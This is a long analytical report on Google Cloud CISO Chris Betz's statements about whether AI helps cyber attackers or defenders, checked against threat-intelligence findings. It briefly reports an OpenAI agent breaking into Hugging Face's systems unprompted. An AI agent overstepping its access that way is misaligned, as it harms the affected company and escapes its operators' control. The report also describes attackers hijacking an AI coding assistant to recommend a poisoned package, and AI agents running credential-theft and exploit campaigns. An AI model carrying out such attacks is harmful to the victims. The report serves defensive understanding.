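# Chris Betz on AI-enabled cyber threats and AI for defenders

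## Who is Chris Betz, and when did he say what about AI?

Chris Betz is the chief information security officer (CISO) of Google Cloud, which rents computing power, storage and AI services to other organisations. He previously held the same post at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. In both jobs he has spoken often about whether AI helps criminals and spies break into computer systems, and whether it helps the people defending those systems even more.

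Betz has become more definite about whether AI favors attackers or defenders. In March 2024, while at AWS, he told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that it was too early to say. In his first *Cloud CISO Perspectives* newsletter as Google Cloud's CISO, he wrote that AI had created "a significant advantage for defenders" (Betz, 2026). It matters when he made each remark and who employed him at the time.

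### From the Air Force to Google Cloud

Betz attended the US Air Force Academy and said in a profile that AWS published that he found computer science and security in the Air Force. He then did intelligence and security work at the National Security Agency, the US agency for electronic espionage and code-breaking. He has also held senior security posts at Microsoft, Apple and the telecommunications company CenturyLink, according to *Google Cloud’s New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses* (Poireault, 2026).

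He then became CISO of Capital One, an American bank that had closed its own data centres and moved all its computing to AWS. In AWS's *How CISOs are Stepping into the Role of Business Leadership*, Betz recalled realising at the bank how much his work relied on AWS's security, and called the AWS job "the absolute pinnacle of a security career". He joined AWS in August 2023. According to CRN's *AWS AI-Powered Security To ‘Accelerate’ Over Next Year*, he took over from CJ Moses, who moved up to CISO of Amazon as a whole.

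Betz had left his post as AWS's security chief by the start of June 2025. Targett (2025), in *Amy Herzog takes on AWS CISO role*, reported his successor's appointment on 4 June, and IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce* (2025) confirms that Herzog replaced him that month.

Betz moved from Amazon to Google in mid-2025 and served as vice-president of infrastructure security. Google Cloud introduced him as its CISO on 15 June 2026. Three weeks later, he told Poireault that this was "simply a title change" and that he had already led the Google Cloud CISO team for a year. The move to Google therefore matters more for following his views than the promotion, which gave him more time with customers but otherwise changed his work little.

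### Some terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. In October 2026, the PHP project and Wiz, a cloud-security company, disclosed two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Wiz had found them with the help of several AI models. In *Responding to core PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619*, Betz and Popa (2026) warned that the flaws could let an attacker without a login run code on a server or read parts of its memory.

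If a criminal had found the PHP flaws first, they would have been zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not had time to fix. Attackers prize zero-days because no patch exists, so even a customer who installs every update on the day it comes out is open to attack.

Many attackers break in by deceiving people rather than by exploiting software flaws. In phishing, an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or other access. Vishing is the same trick by telephone. Google's threat researchers have tracked an extortion group called BlackFile that uses vishing to get into companies' single sign-on systems, where one login opens many applications. Generative AI helps with these attacks because it can write the message or imitate a colleague's voice.

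Generative AI models produce text, code, images or speech in response to a prompt. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, with little or no human direction between them. Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google Cloud, reports in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that companies mostly used AI to look things up in 2025, then in 2026 gave agents the power to call other programs and adjust live systems. In his AWS interviews, Betz talked about generative AI as a tool that helps a security analyst digest information, while at Google he talks about agents that investigate and respond.

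### What a cloud provider's CISO does, and what he can see

While a bank's CISO protects one bank, a cloud provider's CISO protects the machines and networks on which many banks, shops and public bodies run their systems. Under the industry's "shared responsibility model", the provider is broadly responsible for securing the infrastructure, and customers are responsible for the accounts, settings and data they place on it.

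In his AWS interview, Betz divided a CISO's job into four tasks: agreeing with the business on how much risk it will accept, reporting honestly how the company measures up, offering ways to close the gap, and holding people to the standard. At AWS he had unusual access to senior leaders for this work. In a June 2024 interview with Amazon, he said that the security team reported directly to the chief executive, and that he met the chief executive and other AWS leaders every week to go over security problems.

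At Google, Betz is responsible for securing Google Cloud and its underlying infrastructure. He also runs the Office of the CISO, which advises customers. Phil Venables, who held the post earlier, told SecurityWeek that the mission included securing the customer as well as the cloud, and that his team also looked at the security of other companies' clouds. Talking to customers and the public is therefore part of Betz's job.

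The position gives Betz a wide view of attacks. Much of that view depends on threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the internet addresses they use, gathered so that defenders can block them. AWS collects some of this intelligence through MadPot, its worldwide network of honeypots, which are decoy systems put on the internet to attract attackers and record what they do. In AWS's *Adapting Security Practices to the New Threat Landscape* (2025), the transcript of a panel at the company's re:Invent conference, Betz said the honeypots alone receive more than 100 million interactions a day.

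Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told the same audience that attackers find a new honeypot in less than 90 seconds and try to break into it in less than three minutes. He said about 23% of the internet's address space also turns over in roughly three minutes, so a week-old list of hostile addresses is badly out of date. He advised letting automation act on threat intelligence without waiting for a person.

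AWS also uses an internal tool called Sonaris to find and block connections that probe large numbers of customer accounts for weaknesses. Amazon says that between May 2023 and April 2024, Sonaris blocked more than 24 billion attempts to scan customers' stored data and nearly 2.6 trillion attempts to find vulnerable services on their virtual servers.

Those totals can't show the effect of AI, because they count probes, and ordinary scripts were probing the internet long before generative AI existed. The period also overlaps with 2023, when attackers seem to have made little use of generative AI. The security firm CrowdStrike "rarely observed" it in malicious operations that year, according to an annual report quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. A honeypot records what a visitor did, but it often takes inference to tell whether a person, a script or a model planned the visit.

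Betz has a different vantage point at Google, which develops its own frontier AI models and employs Mandiant's consultants. Zorz (2026), in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*, quotes him as saying that Google can observe both how developers build large language models and how adversaries target them. Betz also called the company's threat-intelligence network the most comprehensive in the world. That is a sales claim, but Google can observe both development and attacks, and few other companies can.

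### The statements in order

AI was one of several subjects Betz addressed while at AWS. The company's published running order for his keynote at re:Inforce, its security conference, lists the generative AI segment as starting almost 54 minutes into a programme of about 76 minutes, after segments on processor chips, programming languages and login security. Pluralsight's *AWS re:Inforce* (2024) describes most of the event as being about people, trust and culture.

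At Google, Betz frames nearly everything he publishes around AI. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Betz and Cade (2026) wrote for company boards about what directors should ask their security chiefs. Even when he defended old-fashioned precautions in his August newsletter, he gave AI as the reason, Tarre (2026) reported in *Google Cloud urges stronger cyber basics amid AI attacks*.

| Date | Employer | Occasion | Main point about AI |
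|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | AWS | Interview with Cybersecurity Dive | Too early to say whether attackers or defenders gain, though defenders may have an edge |
| March 2024 | AWS | Interview with CRN | Generative AI already helps AWS's security teams and may change how people find vulnerabilities within five years |
| June 2024 | AWS | re:Inforce keynote, as outlined by AWS | New AI feature for querying activity logs, in a talk that ranged well beyond AI |
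| Published January 2025 | AWS | re:Invent panel, transcript from AWS | AI changes constantly, so staff must feel free to question the usual process |
| 15 June 2026 | Google | Newsletter by Betz | AI has strengthened attackers but gives defenders a significant advantage |
| 7 July 2026 | Google | Infosecurity Magazine interview by Poireault | The human expert matters most, then the software around the model, then the model |
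| 31 July 2026 | Google | Newsletter by Betz and Cade | An organisation's knowledge of its own systems is the defender's advantage |
| August 2026 | Google | Newsletter, as reported by Tarre | Faster attacks make patching and multi-factor authentication more important |
| 21 October 2026 | Google | Blog post by Betz and Popa | AI models helped find and fix two critical flaws in PHP |
| 24 November 2026 | Google | Help Net Security interview by Zorz | Autonomous attacks move too fast for defences that wait on human reactions |

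The first Google newsletter came out seventeen months after the re:Invent panel was published. In that time Betz changed companies and, by his own account, AI models became far faster at finding vulnerabilities. Both developments probably changed his views, but the public record gives no way to separate their effects.

### Interviews, newsletters and sales

Everything in the table comes from Betz, an executive whose employers sell AI and security products. It is good evidence of what he thinks, or at least of what he is willing to say in public, but much weaker evidence of how well the products work.

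Betz often promotes AWS or Google products when he discusses AI security. When CRN asked what customers should worry about, much of his answer concerned Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. He also said that CodeWhisperer, Amazon's coding assistant, was the only one he knew of with built-in security scanning. The four lessons from Google's experience in his June 2026 newsletter match the four steps of AI Threat Defense, a product framework that Google had recently introduced. He ends the July newsletter by advising boards to consider "technologies like AI Threat Defense". When Zorz asked in November which security prediction had aged worst, Betz named the industry's faith in manual work, then added that Google had predicted the rise of autonomous threats and was building AI Threat Defense to counter them.

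Company statistics need similar care. On the re:Invent panel, Betz said AWS had denied over 24 billion attempts to list customers' storage and more than 2.6 trillion attempts to find vulnerable services "in the last year". Amazon had published those Sonaris totals in June 2024, for the twelve months ending that April, but had given the second as "nearly" 2.6 trillion. The discrepancy is small, but outsiders can't check either version because AWS holds the records.

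In 2024, when Betz worked at AWS, he called generative AI "a tool in the toolbox" and said it was no magic wand. Although he was playing down a technology that AWS sold, his caution fitted the company's position. Cybersecurity Dive noted in the same article that AWS as a whole was taking a cautious line while Microsoft and Google rushed to scale up their AI products. His confidence now also fits Google's position, so his earlier caution isn't necessarily the more independent view.

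Some of his remarks go against his employer's interest and deserve more weight. He told Poireault that his teams use many models besides Google's, and that Google Cloud takes part in Project Glasswing, a security initiative run by the rival AI developer Anthropic. He also said that a weaker model used by a good expert, with good software around it, beats the best model without them. That claim does little to help a company sell a frontier model, although Google Cloud also sells the surrounding software.

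CRN published a condensed and edited interview, with no outside evidence alongside Betz's answers. Cybersecurity Dive presented his doubts about an AI crime wave alongside CrowdStrike's findings for 2023, so readers could compare his impression with what another company's investigators had seen.

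## Does AI help attackers, according to Betz, and was he right?

In March 2024, Betz thought AI could help attackers but doubted that it had changed much yet. "I'm not sure that the sky is falling," he told Cybersecurity Dive. He thought attackers could gain significant leverage in social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up access, and in developing code faster. Whether they would was "hard to read at this point". He said attackers had always had the same tools as everyone else, but that some of the threats were real.

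The journalist made a stronger claim in the same article, writing that the security industry had seen no evidence for broad fears of quicker, more frequent or more damaging attacks. The journalist cited CrowdStrike's finding that generative AI rarely turned up in malicious operations during 2023. That finding fits Betz's caution, but investigators can only count the AI use they recognise, and they can't tell from a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, so actual use was probably higher.

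By June 2026, Betz was writing about adversaries with "unprecedented scale, speed, and sophistication". Most of the public evidence for his claims comes from Mandiant and from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers. Both are part of Google, Betz's employer. Their detailed case reports can show that something has happened but not how common it is.

### Zero-days developed with AI

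In his June newsletter, Betz wrote that AI-powered attackers were developing zero-day exploits by analysing configurations, firmware (the software built into devices such as routers) and binaries (programs in the compiled form that a computer runs), as well as source code.

By then, Google had published one case of a criminal zero-day that it believed AI had helped develop. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration tool. The exploit let them skip the second step of a login, although they still needed a valid password. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. The analysts were highly confident that a model had helped because the code looked like a model's work, with textbook formatting,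 many explanatory notes and an invented severity score.

The case is good evidence that AI can help criminals obtain a zero-day, but it isn't evidence of a successful attack. It also doesn't support what Betz wrote about binaries and firmware, because it involved an open-source tool, whose source code anyone can read.

GTIG reported that one group of hackers asked Google's Gemini model to help find flaws in router firmware. It also reported that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. GTIG's analysts thought building such a large stock of exploits would be impractical without AI, but this doesn't show how many break-ins followed.

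Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google counted 22 zero-days exploited by attackers in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise fits Betz's claim and may be a sign of wider effects, but the count covers all exploited zero-days, however attackers found them, and August may have been an unusual month.

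### Malware that changes as it runs

Tarre reported that Betz warned in August of malware that uses AI to generate scripts on demand and alter its own code while running. Security software often recognises malware by comparing it with known samples, so a program that keeps changing is harder to catch.

Hackers had such malware well before he mentioned it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2025, described tools in active operations that changed their behaviour while running. The May 2026 edition listed four malware families in which AI helped hide what the program was doing. Two, PromptFlux and HonestCue, requested new or disguised code from Gemini. The other two, CanFail and LongStream, contained harmless filler code that a model had apparently written in advance. LongStream's filler included 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

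Russia-linked hackers used CanFail and LongStream against Ukrainian organisations, so at least some of this malware has reached real targets. But GTIG called the use of AI for concealment "often experimental". We can't tell from a list of malware families whether they get past security software more often than ordinary malware.

The security company ESET first identified PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the assets behind it and found no app containing it in Google's app store.

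The owner of a commercial model can cut off malware that depends on it. Some attackers may already have found a way around this. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes suspected activity by a China-linked group that ran downloadable models inside its victims' cloud systems, where AI companies couldn't see them.

### Deepfakes and phishing

Betz's August list also included vishing and deepfakes, which are fake recordings or video of real people. He said criminals used them for identity theft and business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. He described AI-assisted deception as a current threat, whereas in 2024 he had treated it as a possibility.

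There is reasonable evidence that AI helps attackers prepare. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that it had seen productivity gains in social engineering during the last quarter of 2025. In May it described hackers asking models to map the staff of finance, security and personnel departments at large companies. A criminal can use that information to write a more convincing message to someone with valuable access, and can gather it much faster with AI.

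It is harder to show that AI-written phishing fools more people. Otto's example is a campaign that compromised hundreds of organisations, but that total doesn't show how many would have fallen for messages written by a person.

There is even less public evidence for deepfake fraud. GTIG's May example of voice cloning came from a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that impersonated journalists and didn't involve breaking into companies. The BlackFile extortion group does break in by telephone, but the summary of its campaign in Betz's June newsletter doesn't mention AI. Mandiant found that exploiting software vulnerabilities was the most common way into a victim's systems for the sixth year in a row, so even if AI has made deception more effective, deception isn't yet the main way in.

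### AI tools inside companies

Employees sometimes install AI tools without telling the security team, and Betz warned in August that this creates "shadow agents" inside organisations. He was concerned that AI gives attackers something new to exploit, even if they don't use AI themselves.

Mandiant investigated an example at a software company. An attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. After the developer's machine installed it, the attacker stole login credentials and released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, into about 100 internal code repositories. The worm stole source code. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which another employee later installed.

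This attack succeeded through an AI tool. But Mandiant didn't describe the assistant as unauthorised, so the case suggests that approved tools carry much the same danger as the unauthorised ones Betz singled out. Programmers also installed poisoned packages long before they had AI assistants to recommend them.

Attackers also steal companies' AI systems. SiliconANGLE reported that Mandiant worked on several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers took models, prompts and source code. One healthcare company lost drug research along with a model.

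### Six months of work in a few hours

In November, Betz told Zorz that adversaries "compress six months of reconnaissance into hours". The closest published match is a case from the second quarter of 2026. A hacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to run a campaign from there that stole thousands of credentials belonging to others. The campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and the agents handled errors without an operator.

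According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers found no new hacking technique in the campaign, but they were struck by how quickly and independently the agents had combined existing ones. They also found an exposed server from a separate operation, with a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

So there is support for the "hours" in Betz's claim, but he gave no source for the "six months". Quickly sweeping for credentials is also a different task from patiently studying a single target, which usually takes months.

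He argued more broadly that autonomous attacks now move too fast for human defenders. In early September, his own company's analysts would have partly disagreed. They had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, and SecurityBrief Asia reported that their research described an incremental shift.

Ten weeks later, they had seen one. Otto reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that watches for security updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update fixes, then writes and launches an exploit. Data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. GTIG didn't name a group or a state.

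Markovic (2026) noted in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the system attacked flaws that software makers had already patched. Organisations that had installed the updates were therefore protected against those exploits. Betz also told Zorz that adversaries exploit vulnerabilities before vendors know about them, but this case is not an example of that.

People still had some role in the operation. The hackers' configuration file contained instructions for whoever was running the system. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reported that GTIG put the overall threat at a stage where AI models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Most likely, somebody set the system up and then left it to choose and carry out its own attacks.

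John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said these attacks exploit unfixed problems with much greater speed and scale but don't use "groundbreaking methods". That is hard to reconcile with the "unprecedented" sophistication in Betz's June newsletter. Speed can also produce many useless exploits. After vendors patched two PHP vulnerabilities on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Google thought AI had probably written them.

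The best evidence from outside Google comes from an accident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. The agent didn't appear to be aiming at specific targets, so the break-in is little help in understanding how criminals work. But it confirms that an AI agent can get into a real company's systems without a hacker directing it. OpenAI, which California's attorney general is now suing over the incident, had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

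### Do spies hold back?

Betz made an exception for espionage. He told Zorz that criminals "go all-in on autonomous velocity", while state-backed spies often avoid conspicuous, very fast automation because it sets off alarms and could lose them access they want to keep for a long time.

His reasoning makes sense. Otto says the automated tools in GTIG's November report left noisy traces. A thief who needs six hours can tolerate that more easily than a spy who hopes to stay for years.

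The record is more mixed. In September, SiliconANGLE reported that a China-linked espionage group had used Gemini to design an automated framework for the early stages of a break-in. The group did not get past trying to build it, and Google disabled the group's assets. In November, GTIG again described a China-linked group building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. These repeated attempts may mean that such groups still lack working tools.

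Some attackers already use AI during attacks as well as to prepare for them. GTIG's May report describes a suspected China-linked hacker using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a well-known East Asian cybersecurity platform. State groups also use models heavily for research on their own machines, where the work can't trigger a victim's security alerts.

This claim is also hard to test because investigators are least likely to find the quietest intrusions. They would see few cases whether spies avoided AI agents or used them carefully.

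### How far the evidence moved

The journalist's 2024 article named three things to look for: quicker, more frequent and more damaging attacks. The case for quicker attacks is now strong, but frequency is less certain. In *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Woollacott (2026) reported Hultquist's comment that "we can assume" all threat actors use AI and have benefited from it, but that is an expert's working assumption and not a count. The stolen credentials and source code are real losses, but none of these cases includes a comparison showing that attackers would have caused less damage without AI.

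Betz's change of view mostly follows the evidence, though he has sometimes overstated it. In June he wrote about AI-developed zero-days as an established practice when Google had disclosed only one, which the criminals may never have used. His November remarks, made eight days after GTIG reported the first attack without a human in the loop, are better supported. He may also know of cases that Google hasn't published, but outsiders can't count those as support for his claims.

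Some of the increase since CrowdStrike's 2023 finding could reflect better detection. Google can watch hackers misuse Gemini, and its analysts now look for signs of AI in the code they recover. Better detection is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the six-hour campaign and the unattended attacks relied on agents doing work that people had previously directed.

Of the two advantages that Betz thought attackers might gain in 2024, faster code development now has much better support than social engineering.

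## Why does Betz think defenders gain more from AI, and does the argument hold?

Betz has said since 2024 that AI could favour defenders because they know far more than attackers do about the systems they protect. In March of that year, he told Cybersecurity Dive that generative AI could pull together the mass of information that security staff have to understand. Attackers lack such rich data about their targets, he said, so "this could be a case where there's an advantage to the defender". But he said he was more interested in using the technology than in working out which side gained more.

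By June 2026, Betz was calling the advantage "significant", because defenders have "the full business context that adversaries lack". His remarks amount to a short argument:

1. Attackers and defenders have similar AI models.
2. A model is more useful when it has rich data to work with.
3. Defenders have that data about their own systems, and outside attackers don't.
4. Defenders therefore gain more from AI than attackers do.

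In their July newsletter, Betz and Cade listed what an organisation knows about itself: how its applications connect, where its critical data sits, who has access, and which processes the business depends on. Suppose two servers have the same flaw, but one holds test data and the other runs the payroll. They may look identical to an outsider scanning from the internet, but the company knows which one to fix first.

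Even if all this is true, defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do and still suffer more break-ins than before, because they have to protect every system, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, argued in *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage* (2026) that AI reverses this old imbalance, because defenders can see their systems from the inside while attackers can only probe from outside.

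Betz's growing confidence seems odd. In 2024, defenders already knew their own systems better than attackers did. By his account, the change by 2026 was that models could find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers can use that speed too.

### How AI finds vulnerabilities

Betz told CRN in 2024 why he expected generative AI to be good at this work. Older automatic scanners search code for patterns already known to be bad, such as a program passing a visitor's input straight to a database.

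Many flaws have no telltale pattern. For example, a website might check that a customer has logged in before it shows an invoice, but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. Every line of the code looks normal, so to find the mistake, somebody has to follow the request through the program and work out what the programmer meant to allow.

Companies have relied on people to find vulnerabilities in code. Betz said generative AI approximates human reasoning across a body of code, so it can pick out pieces that look vulnerable. A person or another system then checks each one so that programmers don't waste time on false alarms.

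In early 2024 he also told CRN that the way people look at software vulnerabilities "may change dramatically over the next five years". In June 2026 he wrote that a year earlier a good team would have needed months or even years to find thousands of vulnerabilities, and that a team with several AI models could now find as many in hours or minutes. If he's right, the change he forecast took little more than two years.

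He didn't say which team had done this, or whether the "thousands" were confirmed flaws or warnings that still needed checking. The best public figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

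A doubling of disclosures in seven months is a large increase, but it is far smaller than a jump from months to minutes. Disclosures were also rising before AI got good at finding vulnerabilities. In *Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, Greig (2026) cites official US figures showing that yearly submissions to the national vulnerability database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

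GTIG tried to identify the flaws that AI had probably found. Half of them let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance (remote code execution), compared with 26% of other flaws. But GTIG thought much of the difference came from researchers pointing their AI agents at critical infrastructure, so it is weak evidence that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws.

AI has found more flaws than the public count includes, because the public catalogue has no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without adding an entry. Google and Amazon are therefore among the defenders whose gains are hardest to see from outside.

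### A worked example

A hypothetical example can show how much the defender's context might help. Suppose an AI scan of a company's software produces 2,000 findings, and checking confirms that 800 are real vulnerabilities. If its engineers can fix 20 a day, they need 40 days to finish.

The company also knows how its systems connect, so it can work out that only 80 of the 800 are reachable, meaning that an attacker can get to the vulnerable code from outside. If the engineers fix those first, they finish the urgent work in 4 days.

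Suppose an attacker finds one of the 80 reachable flaws at the end of day two. The engineers have fixed 40 of them by then, so there is a 50% chance that the attacker's flaw is still open. If they had worked through all 800 flaws in random order, the chance would have been 95%. Context has greatly reduced the company's risk, but a substantial risk remains.

If AI helps the attacker find five of the 80 flaws instead of one, the chance that at least one of them is still open at the end of day two rises to about 97%. A defender who is ten times more efficient can still lose, because the attacker only has to succeed once.

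The example also favors the defender in some ways. In it, checking the 2,000 findings takes no time, and every fix takes the same effort. It also counts the 720 unreachable flaws as safe to leave, although an intruder who gets in another way, such as with a stolen password, may be able to reach them.

### Fixing takes longer than finding

GTIG saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. That supports Betz's advice to rank flaws by reachability and business importance, since most will probably never matter. However, attackers may still exploit some of the recent ones, and a defender can't know in advance which ones they will pick.

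Attackers are exploiting more vulnerabilities. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reported an average of 18 newly exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Of these, the number that GTIG rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

Most of the growth came from n-days, which are publicly known vulnerabilities that usually have a patch. GTIG thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and announcements and quickly turn them into exploits. Its totals didn't prove this, but the explanation fits the automated attack system it found in November.

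If GTIG is right, defenders' discoveries can help attackers too. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One attack group was exploiting it within four days of the public disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. In the worked example, the engineers would just have been finishing their urgent list when the first group began exploiting the flaw.

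Firefox's developers publish some security fixes in the browser's public code before they ship the release that contains them, so a fix can reveal a flaw before users have the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, describes a controlled test in which a model turned published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The model needed no private knowledge of Firefox or its users.

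This is a more serious problem for Betz's argument than a shortage of context, because more context won't help a user who has no update to install. It does help a company decide what to switch off or isolate while it waits for one.

The people who fix flaws are also under pressure. In late October, a rush of critical disclosures, including the PHP flaws, became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) noted reports that emergency responders were strained, and took this as a sign that the system was working as more people came in to patch the internet. That reading is reasonable, but strained responders are also what one would expect if AI had sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

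### How well do defenders know their own systems?

Betz and Cade wrote that an organisation "knows exactly" how its applications connect. But in the same newsletter they told boards to reduce "visibility gaps" left by a patchwork of security tools, and to ask how the company tracks AI that employees use without permission. A company with those problems doesn't know exactly what it has.

Betz came close to admitting this in August. Tarre reported his view that threat modelling, which means predicting how somebody might attack a system, depends on combining information from source code, cloud architecture, system design and network paths. Security teams can find that hard to do consistently at scale. Much of their context may therefore be in separate places where neither people nor models can use it.

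deSouza's answer is that AI can now join up the scattered data. His example is the bank Morgan Stanley, which he said cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A fall from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is actually about 97%. It's still a big improvement, but the bank is a Google customer with far more money for security than most organisations, and the figures don't show how much of the gain came from context.

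Yinon Costica, co-founder of Google-owned Wiz, makes a more careful version of the argument, in which defenders have to earn their advantage. He told The Edge Singapore that defenders "actually stand a chance to win" if they move first and give their AI better context. He also said that a security programme must start by finding every AI component in use.

Bad records can even make matters worse. If the company in the worked example forgot about an old server and so marked 8 of the 80 reachable flaws as unreachable, those 8 would go to the back of the queue and could wait as long as 40 days. Meanwhile, the company would believe it had finished the urgent work in the first week.

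Attackers sometimes have context too. Much commercial software contains open-source code, which they can study. They have also stolen private source code, as in the poisoned-package attack that Mandiant investigated. An attacker can't learn from code alone where a company runs a program or what data the program handles, so the defender still knows more. But an intruder who is already inside may be able to read the company's documents and network settings and give them to a model, as the defender does.

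### Who has the better models?

Defenders have slightly better AI models than criminals for now. Criminals can run downloadable models, known as open-weight models, without AI companies seeing what they do. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

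The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap with slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. So defenders have a head start, but it may be shrinking. GLM 5.3 also wrote exploits in the Firefox test despite being half a year behind.

Some AI companies try to lengthen the head start by giving their strongest models to defenders first. Google took this approach in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which would go first to vetted defenders through the Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*. A few months of early access lets defenders find and fix flaws before criminals have a comparable tool.

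It can't help organisations that aren't admitted or that install updates late. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have warned that AI is speeding up cyber threats. Risky Business' *Srsly Risky Biz*, a security newsletter, took the warning to mean that governments no longer think they can keep these capabilities away from malicious users, and agreed that they can't.

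Defenders need computing power as well as access to a good model. Betz told Poireault that one of his biggest challenges was getting his teams more AI capacity. If a company with its own frontier lab has this problem, a hospital or a town council is likely to face a much worse shortage. Defenders also have to pay to scan everything, while an attacker can spend $1,000 on a single exploit.

Betz doesn't assume that defenders will always have better models. In June he advised them to plan for a time when attackers' models become more advanced. Defenders' whole advantage would then have to come from context and from how quickly they fix problems.

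### How long might an advantage last?

The well-known security writer Bruce Schneier expects an arms race lasting several years. In a February 2026 interview with Google's security podcast, published in *How AI can boost defenders* (Rosenblatt, 2026), he said attackers would benefit more in the short term because the world runs on a huge amount of old, vulnerable code and attackers can adopt new tools without bureaucracy or procurement. He said he had not yet seen good defensive AI tools.

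Schneier also thinks AI will probably favor defenders in the long run, but his reason is that a flaw is gone for good once a defender fixes it. He imagines programmers building AI vulnerability finders into their tools and producing new software that is nearly free of bugs. Software makers could do that without special knowledge of each customer's systems, so his forecast could come true even if Betz is wrong about context.

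He also saw economic obstacles, which more context does not remove. Companies often find it cheaper to stay vulnerable than to pay for security, because other people bear much of the cost of a breach. And a company whose AI keeps finding flaws in purchased software will run into trouble with the vendor if it wants to change that software every other day.

Amazon's Steve Schmidt said in an interview carried by The Stack that defenders were already getting far more out of AI than attackers were. He said they had the advantage "at least for a brief period of time", but he didn't know whether it would last.

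The interview is undated, but Schmidt said nobody at Amazon had yet seen AI carry out a sophisticated attack from start to finish when given only a plain instruction. He was therefore comparing defenders with weaker attackers than those GTIG described in November 2026. Schmidt and Schneier disagree about whether attackers or defenders were ahead when they spoke, and neither they nor Betz have given measurements that could settle it.

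### Do basic controls still matter?

In August 2026, Betz argued that AI makes old-fashioned precautions more important. He named regular patching, multi-factor authentication (which adds a second step to a login) and Zero Trust, in which a system checks every request for access, even one from inside the company's own network. He said "foundational strength" would be the main difference between organisations that withstand attacks and those that don't.

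He has good reason to think so. A second login step can stop a criminal who has stolen a password, no matter how convincing the AI-written message that tricked the employee was. Zero Trust makes it harder for an intruder to move from one system to the next. Patching fixes the known vulnerabilities (n-days) behind most of the growth in exploitation. None of these defenses is perfect. For example, the criminal zero-day that Google disclosed in May was designed to get past a second login step.

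A month earlier, though, Betz had told Poireault that "we can't bring traditional security to an AI-first battle". The two remarks seem contradictory, since patches and login checks are traditional security measures.

They are consistent if by "traditional security" he meant people doing the work by hand. That's roughly how he described the problem to Zorz in November. His examples were analysts piecing together logs from eight consoles, staff approving every defensive action, and developers waiting weeks for a security review. A login check has none of those delays because it runs instantly, without anyone watching.

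Betz lists patching among the basics, but in many companies it still depends on people testing updates and finding a quiet night to install them. A company that patches by hand once a month has the control he recommends but still works in the slow way he says has failed. It may get more protection from switching on automatic updates, which need no AI, than from buying a model to find more flaws.

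## How have Betz's security teams at AWS and Google used AI?

At AWS, Betz mostly described generative AI as a way to save his security staff time on reading, writing and answering questions. At Google, he describes AI agents that search code for flaws, write the fixes and respond to attacks, while people check some of the results.

### Summaries and quick answers at AWS

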